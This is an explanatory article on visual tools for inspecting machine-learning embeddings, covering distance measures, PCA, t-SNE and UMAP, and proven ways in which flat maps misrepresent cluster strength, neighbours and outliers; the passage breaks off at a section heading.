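# Interactive visual tools for inspecting learned representations: whole-space maps, neighbourhood views and their limits

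## Learned representations and the two ways of looking at them

Machine-learning models turn words, sentences, images, songs and other objects into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, and compute with them. An embedding commonly has several hundred entries, sometimes several thousand, and a person learns almost nothing by reading them one after another. Researchers have therefore built interactive visual tools for inspecting embeddings. Most of these tools draw a flat map on which each object is a dot, and many also list the objects closest to whichever dot the user picks. The map and the list are computed from the same embeddings, but they suit different questions and can mislead in different ways.

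### Where embeddings come from

An embedding is a vector, an ordered list of numbers, that a model assigns to one object. Just as two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, 768 numbers fix a point in a space of 768 dimensions. An embedding space consists of all the embeddings that one model assigns to one set of objects, together with a rule for measuring the distance between them. Papers use the word "embedding" in other senses too. *Embedding Projector* (Smilkov, Reif and colleagues, 2016) uses it for the whole mapping from inputs to points, while *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the flat picture made from those points. "Projection" and "map" are less ambiguous names for that picture.

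Some models are built only to produce embeddings. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Google. The model splits a text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a vector of 512 numbers for each. These vectors pass through the 24 layers of a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, where each token's vector is updated with information from the tokens on both sides. The model then averages the token vectors, expands the average from 512 numbers to 768 with a linear map, and scales the result to length 1. Separate encoders convert images, sound and video into token-like vectors that follow the same path, so a photograph and its caption can lie near each other in one space. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same design for a larger Google model with 3,072 numbers per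 object.

Older models work with fewer dimensions. Word2vec, from 2013, represents each word with 300 numbers, and CLIP, which handles both images and text, represents each item with 768, according to *WizMap* (Wang, Hohman and Chau, 2023). Embeddings can also be a by-product of a network that classifies or generates things. The network computes a set of numbers, called activations, for each input at every layer, and a researcher can save the activations of one hidden layer and use them as embeddings. Each layer of the network therefore has a different embedding space.

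### Distance and neighbours

Two measures of closeness dominate. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, extended from two or three dimensions to $D$:

$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{D}(x_i-y_i)^2}$$

Cosine similarity ignores how long the vectors are and compares only the directions in which they point:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{D}x_i\,y_i}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

Here $\|x\|$ is the length of $x$. The value is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

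The two measures can disagree about which object is nearest. Suppose $x=(3,4)$, $y=(6,8)$ and $z=(4,3)$. The straight-line distance from $x$ is 5 to $y$ and about 1.4 to $z$, so $z$ is nearer. But $y$ is nearer by cosine similarity, because it points in the same direction as $x$ and has a similarity of 1, while $z$ has a similarity of 0.96. For vectors of length 1, $d(x,y)^2 = 2-2\cos(x,y)$, so both measures put the neighbours in the same order. The final division in EmbeddingGemma 2 ensures this agreement by scaling its vectors to length 1.

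Closeness carries meaning only because training put it there. Shanbhogue and colleagues train on pairs, each made up of a query $q$ and a target $p^+$ that belongs with it, such as a question and a passage that answers it. Apart from a correction for duplicates, the quantity that training pushes down is

$$-\log\frac{e^{\cos(q,p^+)/\tau}}{e^{\cos(q,p^+)/\tau}+\sum_{p^-}e^{\cos(q,p^-)/\tau}}$$

The $p^-$ are targets that do not belong with the query. Most come from the other pairs in the same batch, and some tasks add a deliberately difficult target. The constant $\tau$ controls how heavily the formula weighs small differences in similarity. The quantity falls when the query moves towards its own target and away from the others. Two objects are therefore near each other in such a space roughly when they resemble pairs that went together in the training data, and a model trained on different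 pairs may give the same object other neighbours.

An object's $k$ nearest neighbours are the $k$ other objects closest to it under the distance measure the user has chosen, where $k$ is a small number such as 10. Together they form its neighbourhood.

### Why single coordinates are hard to read

In an ordinary data table, each column has a meaning, such as a person's age or the activity of a gene. Smilkov and colleagues point out that older visualization systems relied on this, but that the coordinates of an embedding typically have no such meaning. For example, a user cannot look up coordinate 412 of a song's embedding to find out how musical the song is.

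In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) imagine multiplying every word embedding by a random invertible matrix $M$ and multiplying the network's next set of weights by $M^{-1}$. The two changes cancel, so the model gives the same output for every input, although every coordinate of every embedding now holds a different number. The model's behaviour therefore gives no reason to prefer the old coordinates to the new ones.

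If the matrix is a rotation $Q$, the distances survive too. A rotation satisfies $Q^\top Q=I$, so

$$\|Qx-Qy\|^2=(x-y)^\top Q^\top Q\,(x-y)=\|x-y\|^2$$

and each object keeps exactly the neighbours it had. *Rotations and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017) makes the same observation for cosines and adds a practical worry: even where someone does find a meaning in one coordinate, retraining the model from a different random start may lose it. Not every harmless change of the weights is harmless to the geometry, however. *Optimal Allocation of Embedding Dimensions under Finite-Sample Constraints* (2026) contains a proof that rotations and reflections leave a model's predictions alone, with the caution that an arbitrary invertible matrix can stretch or squash the space and so alter the Euclidean distances.

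This shows that the coordinates could be arbitrary. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether they remain arbitrary after training, using 12 language models. They ran 627 sentences through pairs of models, matched each unit of one model to the unit of the other that correlated with it best, and measured the correlation on sentences they had held back. Then they rotated one model's space at random and repeated the test. If the axes were arbitrary, the rotation would not lower the correlation. The average correlation fell from 0.27 to 0.25, and it fell in all 12 pairs. When they matched the units to brain scans of people reading the same sentences, rotation lowered the correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. So the axes are slightly special, or "partially canonical",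 though some other rotation always did better. An effect of this size matters to a theory of what networks learn, but it is of little help to someone hoping to read an embedding coordinate by coordinate.

Single neurons inside a network may be different. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in one open language model have one main role, counting each neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. But this work defines a neuron narrowly. As Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) explain in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, it is a unit in the middle of one kind of layer, whose value comes from a nonlinear function applied to each unit separately.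 Elhage and colleagues had already noted that such a function breaks the symmetry between axes, since rotating a vector before applying the function generally gives a different result from rotating it afterwards. The finished embedding of a text comes from an average and a linear map, with no such function after them. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, similarly expects networks to squeeze extra features into overlapping directions in the vector that passes from layer to layer, but not in the neurons.

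Some embeddings are designed to have readable coordinates. *Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (2026) surveys several methods that assign a role to each dimension; in one of them, each coordinate is the similarity between the input sentence and a fixed reference text. The general-purpose embeddings that most people encounter lack such coordinates, which leaves distances and directions to examine.

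### The whole space or one object

A screen has two dimensions, so a tool must reduce the dimensions of an embedding space before it can show the whole space. Dimensionality reduction replaces each vector $x$ of $D$ numbers with a vector $z$ of $d$ numbers, where $d$ is much smaller than $D$, and tries to preserve some chosen property of the data. When $d$ is 2 or 3, the result is a projection that a tool can draw. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the data vary most, while t-SNE and UMAP try to keep neighbouring points close together. A global view displays the entire embedding space at once, usually as such a projection. De Bodt and colleagues warn that the reduction typically has to lose information and distort the data.

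A local view shows one object and its $k$ nearest neighbours, which the tool finds using the full vectors, without dimensionality reduction. These neighbours may differ from the dots that surround the object on the map. In *embComp* (2019), a system for comparing embeddings, the local view includes a list of neighbours in order of distance, with the distance beside each.

Both views meet needs that Smilkov and colleagues identified by interviewing engineers and researchers at Google and looking at how people used the company's existing internal tools. Three tasks kept coming up: exploring the neighbourhood of a point, seeing the overall geometry and finding clusters, and finding meaningful directions. The interviews were informal and the paper doesn't give the number of participants, so the list is a guide to what people wanted but not to how many wanted it.

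Their example of a neighbourhood check comes from music. An engineer who has embedded songs for a recommendation system looks up "Stairway to Heaven". Its neighbours should include "Whole Lotta Love", by the same band, but not "Let It Go" from the Disney film *Frozen*. If "Let It Go" appears, the engineer has found a fault before listeners encounter it. If the list looks right, the engineer has some reason to trust the model, at least around that song. The list has to come from the original space, because a map might place the two songs side by side even if they are far apart in that space.

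Someone looking for clusters starts with the whole collection rather than a particular song. They want to see whether it falls into groups, how large those groups are and which items stand apart.

Directions in an embedding space can also have meanings. Subtracting the embedding of "man" from that of "woman" gives a vector that points roughly from male to female, and the differences between other pairs of words can point the same way. Such a direction combines many coordinates, so it can have a meaning even when no single coordinate does. If the space is rotated, the direction rotates with it and keeps its meaning. A tool can arrange all the objects along that direction, which gives a global view with an axis that a person can name. Smilkov and colleagues tried this on common email phrases and found a surprisingly regular relation between those ending in a full stop and those ending in an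 exclamation mark.

*InfoCIR* (2026) counts the Embedding Projector of 2016 among the first practical interfaces for this kind of analysis. Its many successors include WizMap and Nomic Atlas (2023), DataMapPlot and Latent Scope (2024), Apple's Embedding Atlas (2025) and *dtour* (2026). Other tools are more specialized. For example, embComp, the Embedding Comparator and Emblaze are for comparing two spaces, and EmbedVision, which *P3CA* (2026) introduces, is for the embeddings of image models.

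Neither the map nor the neighbour list can replace the other. *Embedding Atlas* (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates its tool on 196,630 wine reviews. An imaginary analyst sees every review on the map, notices clusters by region, and supposes that wines from one region taste alike. A list of one review's ten nearest neighbours would not have prompted that idea, because it leaves out the other 196,619 reviews. Wang and colleagues call it "taxing or even implausible" to grasp the structure of a large space point by point. Yet the analyst cannot tell from the map alone which dots in a cluster are close in the original space, since the projection may have pushed some of them together.

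The neighbour list has no such error, because a full search returns exactly the ten closest reviews for the chosen distance. But the embeddings in this example come from the text of the reviews, so two wines may be neighbours because their reviewers mention the same valley, whatever the wines taste like. To find out why wines are neighbours, the analyst would have to open some lists and read the reviews. Many users do go back and forth between the map and the lists, and one of the 13 interviewed for *Embedding Comparator* (Boggust, Carter and Satyanarayan, 2019) called this routine "global check and local check".

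## How a projection draws the whole space

The "global check" depends on the method that computes the map, because different methods can draw the same embeddings very differently. PCA calculates each dot's position from a formula. t-SNE and UMAP start with a rough layout and gradually move the dots until neighbours in the original space lie near each other. A gap between two groups of dots therefore has a different meaning on a PCA map than on a t-SNE or UMAP map.

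### PCA

PCA first centres the data by subtracting the average embedding from every embedding, so that the cloud of points has its middle at zero. It then finds the direction in which the centred points spread out most. The position of a point $x_i$ along a direction $u$ of length 1 is $u^\top x_i$, and the variance along $u$ is the average square of these positions:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u^\top x_i)^2=u^\top C\,u,\qquad C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i x_i^\top$$

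The eigenvectors of the matrix $C$ solve the problem exactly. The eigenvector $u_1$ with the largest eigenvalue is the direction of greatest variance, and its eigenvalue $\lambda_1$ is the variance along it. The next eigenvector, $u_2$, has the greatest variance of all directions at right angles to $u_1$. A flat PCA map puts each object at $(u_1^\top x,\;u_2^\top x)$ and keeps this share of the variance:

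$$\frac{\lambda_1+\lambda_2}{\lambda_1+\lambda_2+\dots+\lambda_D}$$

A PCA map keeps as much of the variance as any linear projection onto two dimensions can, and *StarMAP* (2025) describes it as "the largest shadow of the data". The share it keeps can still be small. In the examples of de Bodt and colleagues, two components kept 49.1% of the variance for a set of mouse brain cells, after some preprocessing, but only 6.6% for the embeddings of 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia.

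PCA is repeatable because it has no random start and no settings to tune. Anyone who runs it on the same data gets the same map, except that the map may be mirrored, since $u$ and $-u$ serve equally well. A new sample of objects can still change the directions, especially when several eigenvalues are almost equal.

The hidden directions explain how two distant points can land on top of each other. The squared distance between $x$ and $y$ splits into a part that the map shows and a part that it drops:

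$$\|x-y\|^2=\sum_{m=1}^{2}\big(u_m^\top(x-y)\big)^2+\sum_{m=3}^{D}\big(u_m^\top(x-y)\big)^2$$

Suppose $x$ has the values 2, 1 and 6 on the first three components, $y$ has 2, 1 and −6, and they agree on all the others. They share one dot on the map although they are 12 apart. The formula also shows that two objects are always at least as far apart in the original space as their dots are on a PCA map. Dots that touch may therefore belong to objects at any distance. A point that is close to another on the map but not in the original space is called a false neighbour.

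Looking at more components can expose false neighbours. When de Bodt and colleagues mapped the genomes of 3,450 people, one group overlapped others on the first two components but separated from them along the third. The Embedding Projector computes ten components and lets the user plot any two or three of them.

### Does PCA highlight global structure?

Boggust and colleagues made PCA the default in the Embedding Comparator partly because it "highlights, rather than distorts" the global structure of an embedding space. For this they cite *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016), which never discusses PCA and favours t-SNE in its one remark about linear projections. That remark concerns 500 random points from a Gaussian distribution in 100 dimensions, which lie close to a sphere and are spaced fairly evenly. A t-SNE map shows the even spacing, and the article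 calls the map "more accurate than any linear projection could be".

Other papers support the claim better. De Bodt and colleagues scored six methods on four datasets. PCA and multidimensional scaling, which tries to reproduce all the pairwise distances, scored best on global structure, while t-SNE scored best on local structure. *DREAMS* (2025) likewise credits PCA with a good overview and describes t-SNE as distorting global structure. But the PCA map of the Wikipedia paragraphs was a blur, while t-SNE and UMAP showed recognizable topics such as video games and mathematics.

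Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, give a simple case in which PCA fails. They generated ten clusters of 100 points around equidistant centres about 1.4 apart, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each direction. The clusters are distinct, and t-SNE separates them, but PCA does not. The centres spread equally in nine directions, so a two-dimensional map has to drop seven and keeps only about a fifth of the variance. Which two directions remain depends on chance differences in the sample. Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, show that PCA turns another set of ten clusters into a "uniform-looking sea of points".

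So the claim holds when a few directions account for most of the large-scale structure, as they seem to for the brain cells. When that structure is spread across many directions, PCA hides most of it. PCA also distorts distances by shrinking some much more than others, though it never stretches any.

### An axis between two searches

A user who has a particular contrast in mind can replace the principal components with a custom axis. In the Embedding Projector, the user types two searches, and the program averages the embeddings of the objects whose labels match each one. The axis runs from one average, or centroid, to the other. If the centroids are $\bar{x}_A$ and $\bar{x}_B$, the position of an object $x$ is

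$$\frac{a^\top x}{\|a\|},\qquad a=\bar{x}_A-\bar{x}_B$$

Smilkov and colleagues used such an axis for the email phrases that end in a full stop or an exclamation mark. Like a PCA map, the axis leaves out any differences at right angles to the chosen direction, so dissimilar objects can appear at the same position.

The axis can also make the contrast that defines it look more meaningful than it is. The two centroids always appear at their full distance from each other, and in many dimensions even the centroids of random groups are far apart. Two groups of 20 points drawn from the same Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions will be nearly nine standard deviations apart on the axis between their centroids. A clean split between the two sets of search results is therefore weak evidence that the direction means anything. The positions of objects that matched neither search are more informative.

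### t-SNE

Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008. Their paper, which the journal *Computo* reissued as *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2023), presents it as a variation on an earlier method called Stochastic Neighbor Embedding. t-SNE converts the distances between points into probabilities that measure how strongly each point counts as a neighbour of another. It then looks for a layout with similar probabilities, rather than trying to preserve the distances themselves.

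For a point $x_i$, the probability of the neighbour $x_j$ is

$$p_{j|i}=\frac{\exp\!\big(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\!\big(-\|x_i-x_k\|^2/2\sigma_i^2\big)}$$

Suppose a point has only two neighbours, at squared distances 1 and 4, and $\sigma_i=1$. The exponentials are $e^{-1/2}\approx0.61$ and $e^{-2}\approx0.14$. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.82 and 0.18.

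The width $\sigma_i$ decides how quickly the probabilities fall with distance. Users do not set it directly. They choose a perplexity, roughly the number of neighbours to which each point should attend, and the program searches for the $\sigma_i$ that gives every point this value:

$$\text{perplexity}=2^{H_i},\qquad H_i=-\sum_{j\neq i}p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$$

A point with 30 equally likely neighbours and no others has a perplexity of 30. In the example with two neighbours, the perplexity is about 1.6 because the nearer one has most of the probability.

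A point in a dense region gets a small $\sigma_i$, and a point in a sparse region gets a large one. This evens out differences in density. Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE on two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, and the clusters came out about the same size. The size of a cluster on a t-SNE map is therefore weak evidence of its size in the original space.

The two directions of each pair can have different probabilities, since $x_j$ may be the closest neighbour of $x_i$ without the reverse being true. t-SNE averages them, and it defines a matching similarity for the positions $y_i$ and $y_j$ on the map:

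$$p_{ij}=\frac{p_{j|i}+p_{i|j}}{2n},\qquad q_{ij}=\frac{s_{ij}}{\sum_{k\neq l}s_{kl}},\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2}$$

The similarity on the map has a heavy tail, so it falls slowly as the distance grows. With a Gaussian $e^{-d^2}$, as in the older method, two dots at distance 2 have a similarity of 0.018 before the division. With $1/(1+d^2)$, they have to be 7.3 apart to reach the same value. Moderately dissimilar objects can therefore move far apart, which relieves the crowding that occurs when points from a high-dimensional space have to fit on a plane.

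t-SNE then adjusts the positions to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between the two sets of similarities:

$$L=\sum_{i\neq j}p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Each term in the loss is weighted by $p_{ij}$. If two points that are close in the original space end up far apart on the map, $p_{ij}$ is large and $q_{ij}$ is small, so the penalty is large. If two unrelated points end up close together on the map, the penalty is mostly indirect, because the pair uses up some of the total similarity and leaves less for true neighbours. The loss therefore penalises missing neighbours (the first case) more directly than false neighbours (the second).

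At each step, the dot $y_i$ moves in proportion to

$$\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{p_{ij}-q_{ij}}{1+\|y_i-y_j\|^2}\,(y_j-y_i)$$

The formula pulls $y_i$ towards $y_j$ when $p_{ij}$ exceeds $q_{ij}$, because the dots are then too far apart, and pushes it away when $q_{ij}$ is larger. Most implementations also use early exaggeration, which multiplies every $p_{ij}$ by a constant $\alpha$ for the first part of the run. The stronger pull gathers the points into tight clusters that can still move past each other. Van der Maaten and Hinton used $\alpha=4$ for 50 steps, while van der Maaten's later, widely used version uses $\alpha=12$ for 250.

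### UMAP

UMAP also consists of a set of similarities and a layout that imitates them, but it starts by building a graph. McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, derive the method from topology and then describe it in more ordinary terms. Each object becomes a node, with edges to its $k$ nearest neighbours. The program usually finds these neighbours approximately, because an exact search is slow on a large collection. The edge from $x_i$ to $x_j$ has the weight

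$$w_{ij}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(0,\;d(x_i,x_j)-\rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the distance from $x_i$ to its nearest neighbour, and the program chooses $\sigma_i$ so that the weights of the $k$ edges add up to $\log_2 k$. For example, if a point has four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the weights are 1, 0.54, 0.30 and 0.16, which add up to $\log_2 4 = 2$. Neighbours at distances 11, 12, 13 and 14 would have the same weights, because the formula subtracts the distance to the nearest one. Even an isolated point therefore has an edge of weight 1 to its nearest neighbour.

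UMAP combines the two directions of an edge as $v_{ij}=w_{ij}+w_{ji}-w_{ij}w_{ji}$. If the weights were independent probabilities, this would be the chance that at least one of the two edges exists. On the map, the similarity of two dots is

$$q_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+a\,\|y_i-y_j\|^{2b}}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on a setting called min-dist, which controls how tightly dots may pack together. Apart from a constant, the loss is

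$$-\sum_{i\neq j}\Big[v_{ij}\log q_{ij}+(1-v_{ij})\log(1-q_{ij})\Big]$$

The first term pulls connected points together and the second pushes unconnected points apart. Here $q_{ij}$ depends only on dots $i$ and $j$, whereas in t-SNE it also depends on a sum over the whole map.

The program uses sampling to avoid calculating this loss over all pairs of points. *GPUMAP* (2026) explains that an edge's weight determines how often the program picks it. Each time, the program pulls the edge's two ends together, then pushes one end away from a few randomly chosen points. This also changes the balance between the pulls and pushes. *ibUMAP* (2026) states that the implementation does not optimize the loss that motivates UMAP.

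That balance explains much of the visible difference between UMAP and t-SNE. According to de Bodt and colleagues, UMAP's clusters are more compact because it has the stronger attraction, and the different formulas for the edge weights matter little. In a short comparison in *Reviewer #2*, van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025) also found that UMAP differs mainly in how it arranges the points, not in how it models their relationships. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, UMAP drew larger and more clearly separated clusters, while t-SNE brought out smaller ones, such as individual countries within the world countries topic.

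t-SNE and UMAP also have much in common with spectral clustering, which groups the nodes of a graph using eigenvectors. *UMAP Is Spectral Clustering on the Fuzzy Nearest-Neighbor Graph* (2026) rewrites the UMAP loss as spectral clustering plus a repulsive term. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, show that t-SNE behaves like spectral clustering during strong early exaggeration, and they warn against using either of these two methods to verify the other. For the same reason, finding a cluster on both a t-SNE and a UMAP map does not provide two independent pieces of evidence for it.

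### Starting layouts, random seeds and settings

Neither t-SNE nor UMAP is guaranteed to find the best layout. Both stop at a layout that small moves would not improve much, and different starting positions can lead to different results. The original t-SNE starts from random positions. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws, makes a run repeatable on the same software, but doesn't make its layout better than one from another seed.

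A bad random start can spoil t-SNE's picture of even a very simple shape. Linderman and Steinerberger ran t-SNE with default settings on a line in three dimensions, and the random start tangled the line in a way that later steps could not undo. Wattenberg and colleagues ran t-SNE five times on a trefoil knot, a closed loop in three dimensions. At perplexity 2, two runs produced a circle and three produced different broken shapes. At perplexity 50, all five runs produced the same picture apart from its orientation.

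UMAP normally starts from the eigenvectors of its neighbour graph, which give a rough arrangement of the whole space, but the final map is still partly random. *Harnessing Data Asymmetry in Manifold Learning* (2026) points out that the random choice of points to push away affects every later step, and that running several processor threads adds more variation.

The starting layout also affects comparisons between UMAP and t-SNE. McInnes and colleagues wrote that UMAP "arguably preserves more of the global structure" than t-SNE, but comparing UMAP with an informative start to t-SNE with a random one does not isolate the effect of the method. *The Tree-SNE Tree Exists* (2025) cites a paper whose title states that UMAP has no such advantage when both methods start from the same layout. De Bodt and colleagues recommend informative starts for both methods.

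The main setting of t-SNE is the perplexity, for which its inventors suggested values between 5 and 50. Very low values make random clumps look like clusters. At perplexity 2, Wattenberg and colleagues obtained "dramatic clusters" from 500 random points in 100 dimensions. The best value can also depend on the number of points. When they mapped three clusters of 50 points each, with one pair five times as far apart as another, a perplexity of 50 reproduced the spacing well, but no value they tried did so when each cluster had 200 points. They also found it important to run the program until the layout settled, because maps from unfinished runs can show oddly pinched shapes.

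In UMAP, the number of neighbours $k$ has a similar role. When McInnes and colleagues used points sampled uniformly at random from a cube, low values of $k$ produced structure that came only from the random sampling. Higher values bring out broad structure but average away fine detail. The min-dist setting mostly affects appearance. Low values pack the dots densely, and high values spread them out so that they overlap less.

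### Theorems that clusters stay separate

Linderman and Steinerberger proved that t-SNE can find clusters. They define a cluster by the similarities $p_{ij}$, not the underlying distances, and require any two members to have a similarity above a certain minimum. During early exaggeration, the dots of such a cluster draw together at an exponential rate. The cluster's final size on the map depends on how strongly its members are also attracted to other clusters. The proof covers the usual settings for up to roughly 20,000 points. It does not rule out two clusters shrinking onto the same spot, but they argue that a random start makes this very unlikely.

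Arora and colleagues closed that gap by following the centre of each cluster through the run. They proved that, with a probability of at least 0.99 over the random start, every dot ends up at least twice as far from any dot outside its cluster as from any dot inside it. The data must satisfy two conditions for some $\gamma>0$. First, each cluster must have a value $b$ such that no squared distance between its points is less than $b/(1+\gamma)$, and each point has at least 51% of the cluster within a squared distance of $b$. Second, squared distances between points in different clusters must be at least $(1+\gamma\log n)$ times the larger of the two clusters' values of $b$.

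The theorem has further conditions that ordinary use does not meet. The number of clusters must be much smaller than $n^{1/5}$, which is 10 for 100,000 points. For two clusters in a collection of that size, $\alpha$ would have to be well above 14,000, whereas the standard program uses 12. The result also describes the map at the end of early exaggeration, before the remaining steps rearrange it. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) mentions work on well-clustered real datasets that do not satisfy the separation condition and that t-SNE fails to show properly.

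### The same map from strong and weak clusters

Arora and colleagues, and Linderman and Steinerberger, prove theorems that predict a clustered map from clustered data. But a person looking at a map has to infer the structure of the data from it. Bergam and colleagues (revised 2026) prove that a t-SNE map does not show how strong the clusters in the data are.

The reason lies in the formula for $p_{j|i}$. Take again the point with neighbours at squared distances 1 and 4, whose probabilities are 0.82 and 0.18. Now give every point a private extra coordinate, in which it has the value $\sqrt{50}$ and all other points have 0. Any two points differ by $\sqrt{50}$ in two of these coordinates, so every squared distance grows by $50+50=100$. The first probability becomes

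$$\frac{e^{-101/2}}{e^{-101/2}+e^{-104/2}}=\frac{e^{-50}\,e^{-1/2}}{e^{-50}\,\big(e^{-1/2}+e^{-2}\big)}\approx0.82$$

The factor $e^{-50}$ cancels, so both probabilities are unchanged. But the distances have gone from 1 and 2 to $\sqrt{101}\approx10.05$ and $\sqrt{104}\approx10.20$, so the farther neighbour is now only about 1.5% farther away than the nearer one, instead of twice as far. The same cancellation occurs for every $\sigma_i$, so the search for the $\sigma_i$ that gives the chosen perplexity also ends at the same value. Since t-SNE uses the embeddings only through these probabilities, it produces the same map if it starts from the same initial layout.

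Bergam and colleagues measure the strength of clusters with the silhouette score. For each point, $a$ is its average distance to the other points in its cluster, $b$ is its average distance to the points in the closest other cluster, and the score is $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. A score near 1 indicates a strong cluster and 0 indicates none. If the near neighbour in the example belongs to the point's own cluster and the far one to another, the extra coordinates reduce the score from 0.5 to about 0.015. The general theorem applies to any dataset and any division of it into clusters of at least two points. For every $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, there is another dataset with $\varepsilon$ times the original average silhouette score and exactly the same possible t-SNE outputs at every perplexity. Even a map with a perfect score of 1 can come from data with a score arbitrarily close to 0.

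They also built such an "impostor" for measurements of 2,638 blood cells. The impostor data had much weaker clusters than the real data, but the t-SNE maps of the two were practically indistinguishable. The order of the distances did not change, so each cell kept the same nearest neighbours. A t-SNE map may thus correctly show which objects are nearest to each other without showing how much nearer they are.

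An exact impostor for $n$ objects may need as many as $n-1$ dimensions. For a large collection, that is far more than a text model provides. Many people also reduce their data with PCA before running t-SNE, which breaks the exact cancellation. But in tests with 1,000 points from two Gaussian clusters, datasets with very different cluster strengths still gave similar maps after PCA.

Something close to the private coordinates can arise naturally, since independent noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance. When Bergam and colleagues increased the number of dimensions in two-cluster data from 250 to 4,000, the distances became more and more alike, but the t-SNE map hardly changed. They acknowledge that this can be an advantage, because if the extra distance is only noise, t-SNE removes it and shows the underlying groups.

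This is why the positive and the negative theorems can both hold. A cluster in the sense of Linderman and Steinerberger is a pattern in the similarities, which the added coordinates do not change. Arora and colleagues state their conditions in distances, but in many dimensions clusters can count as "well-separated" even when their centres are close relative to their radii. For Gaussian clusters in $d$ dimensions, their theorem needs the centres to be only about $d^{1/4}$ apart, up to logarithmic factors, while the radius of each cluster is about $d^{1/2}$. In 10,000 dimensions, for example, two such clusters could have a radius of 100 and centres 40 apart. Two points from the same cluster would typically be about 141 apart, and two from different clusters about 147. t-SNE can turn a consistent difference of this size into two clear islands. The islands correspond to real clusters, but the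 empty space between them does not indicate a large distance in the original space.

Li and Mossel raise a different problem, with the loss itself. If all the points are equally far from each other, the layout with the lowest possible loss puts every dot in the same place. They prove nearly the same for random points on a sphere in many dimensions, with $\sigma_i$ fixed, where the best layout squeezes almost all of the points into a tiny region. This remains true after removing a thin band around the equator, although Arora and colleagues' results suggest that t-SNE should then separate the two halves. The halves may appear when one zooms in on the tiny region, with many false neighbours inside each, and the numerical examples mostly support this explanation. The separation might also fade after early exaggeration, or t-SNE might stop at a layout that has a higher loss but is more useful.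 *On the continuum limit of t-SNE for data visualization* (2026) refers to work suggesting that the movement of the dots matters more than the loss it is supposed to minimize, and the shortcut in UMAP also suggests this.

### Small changes and outliers

Because t-SNE can magnify small differences in distance, it can also magnify small errors. Bergam and colleagues prove that any two maps t-SNE can produce from $n$ points can come from two datasets whose squared distances differ by an arbitrarily small percentage. In both datasets, the points are almost equally far apart. In a demonstration with 200 such points, changes of 1% or less produced completely different pictures. The theorem is a reason for caution when distances are all nearly the same, as is common in high-dimensional data, but it does not imply that every dataset is this fragile.

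Adding a single point can have a similar effect. The same researchers drew 400 points from two Gaussian clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both clusters. They then added one point at the average of all the others, and the clusters disappeared from the map. In so many dimensions, the squared distance between two members of a cluster is about 4,000, but from a member to the new point it is only a little over 2,000. The new point therefore became the nearest neighbour of most of the others and received much of their probability. Adding this point does not affect PCA, because a point at the average changes neither the average nor the directions of greatest variance.

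For the lowest perplexity, 1, they prove that adding one point can make a dataset with clear clusters (a silhouette score of 0.42) indistinguishable from a dataset with none. Experiments at ordinary perplexities show similar damage. One used embeddings of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 points, each partway between the centre of a group and some random articles, halved the silhouette score of the articles on the map. These points were designed to cause damage, and the experiments do not show how often ordinary data contain similar points.

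t-SNE also hides outliers. Bergam and colleagues measure an outlier by the width of the empty gap between it and the other points, divided by the diameter of those other points (or by 1, if the diameter is smaller). They prove that on a finished t-SNE map this ratio cannot exceed about 3.27 when $n$ is large, however far away the outlier is in the original data. In practice, they rarely saw a ratio above 0.2. The limit exists because the probabilities of each point's neighbours add up to 1 even if those neighbours are all far away. An outlier therefore always has some share of the total similarity, and the layout has to keep it near other points.

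In a sample of 5,050 records of financial activity, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA separated most of the frauds from the other records, while t-SNE mixed them together. Similarly, when the researchers added 1,100 distant outliers to the news articles, the clusters on the t-SNE map looked as good as before, and nothing on the map showed which points were outliers.

These theorems apply only to t-SNE, but Bergam and colleagues repeated several of the experiments with UMAP. The impostor of the blood cell data again produced much the same clusters, though in different positions, and tiny changes to nearly equidistant points still produced very different maps. Adding a single point disrupted the map less than it did with t-SNE, but adding several could still change the clusters considerably. UMAP also hid distant outliers, and tended to place them deep inside clusters, where t-SNE more often left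 them at the edge.

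## What every flat map loses and how the loss is measured

Bergam and colleagues prove their theorems only for t-SNE, but no method can draw a faithful flat map of every dataset. An example with one object and six neighbours shows why.

### Six neighbours that do not fit on a plane

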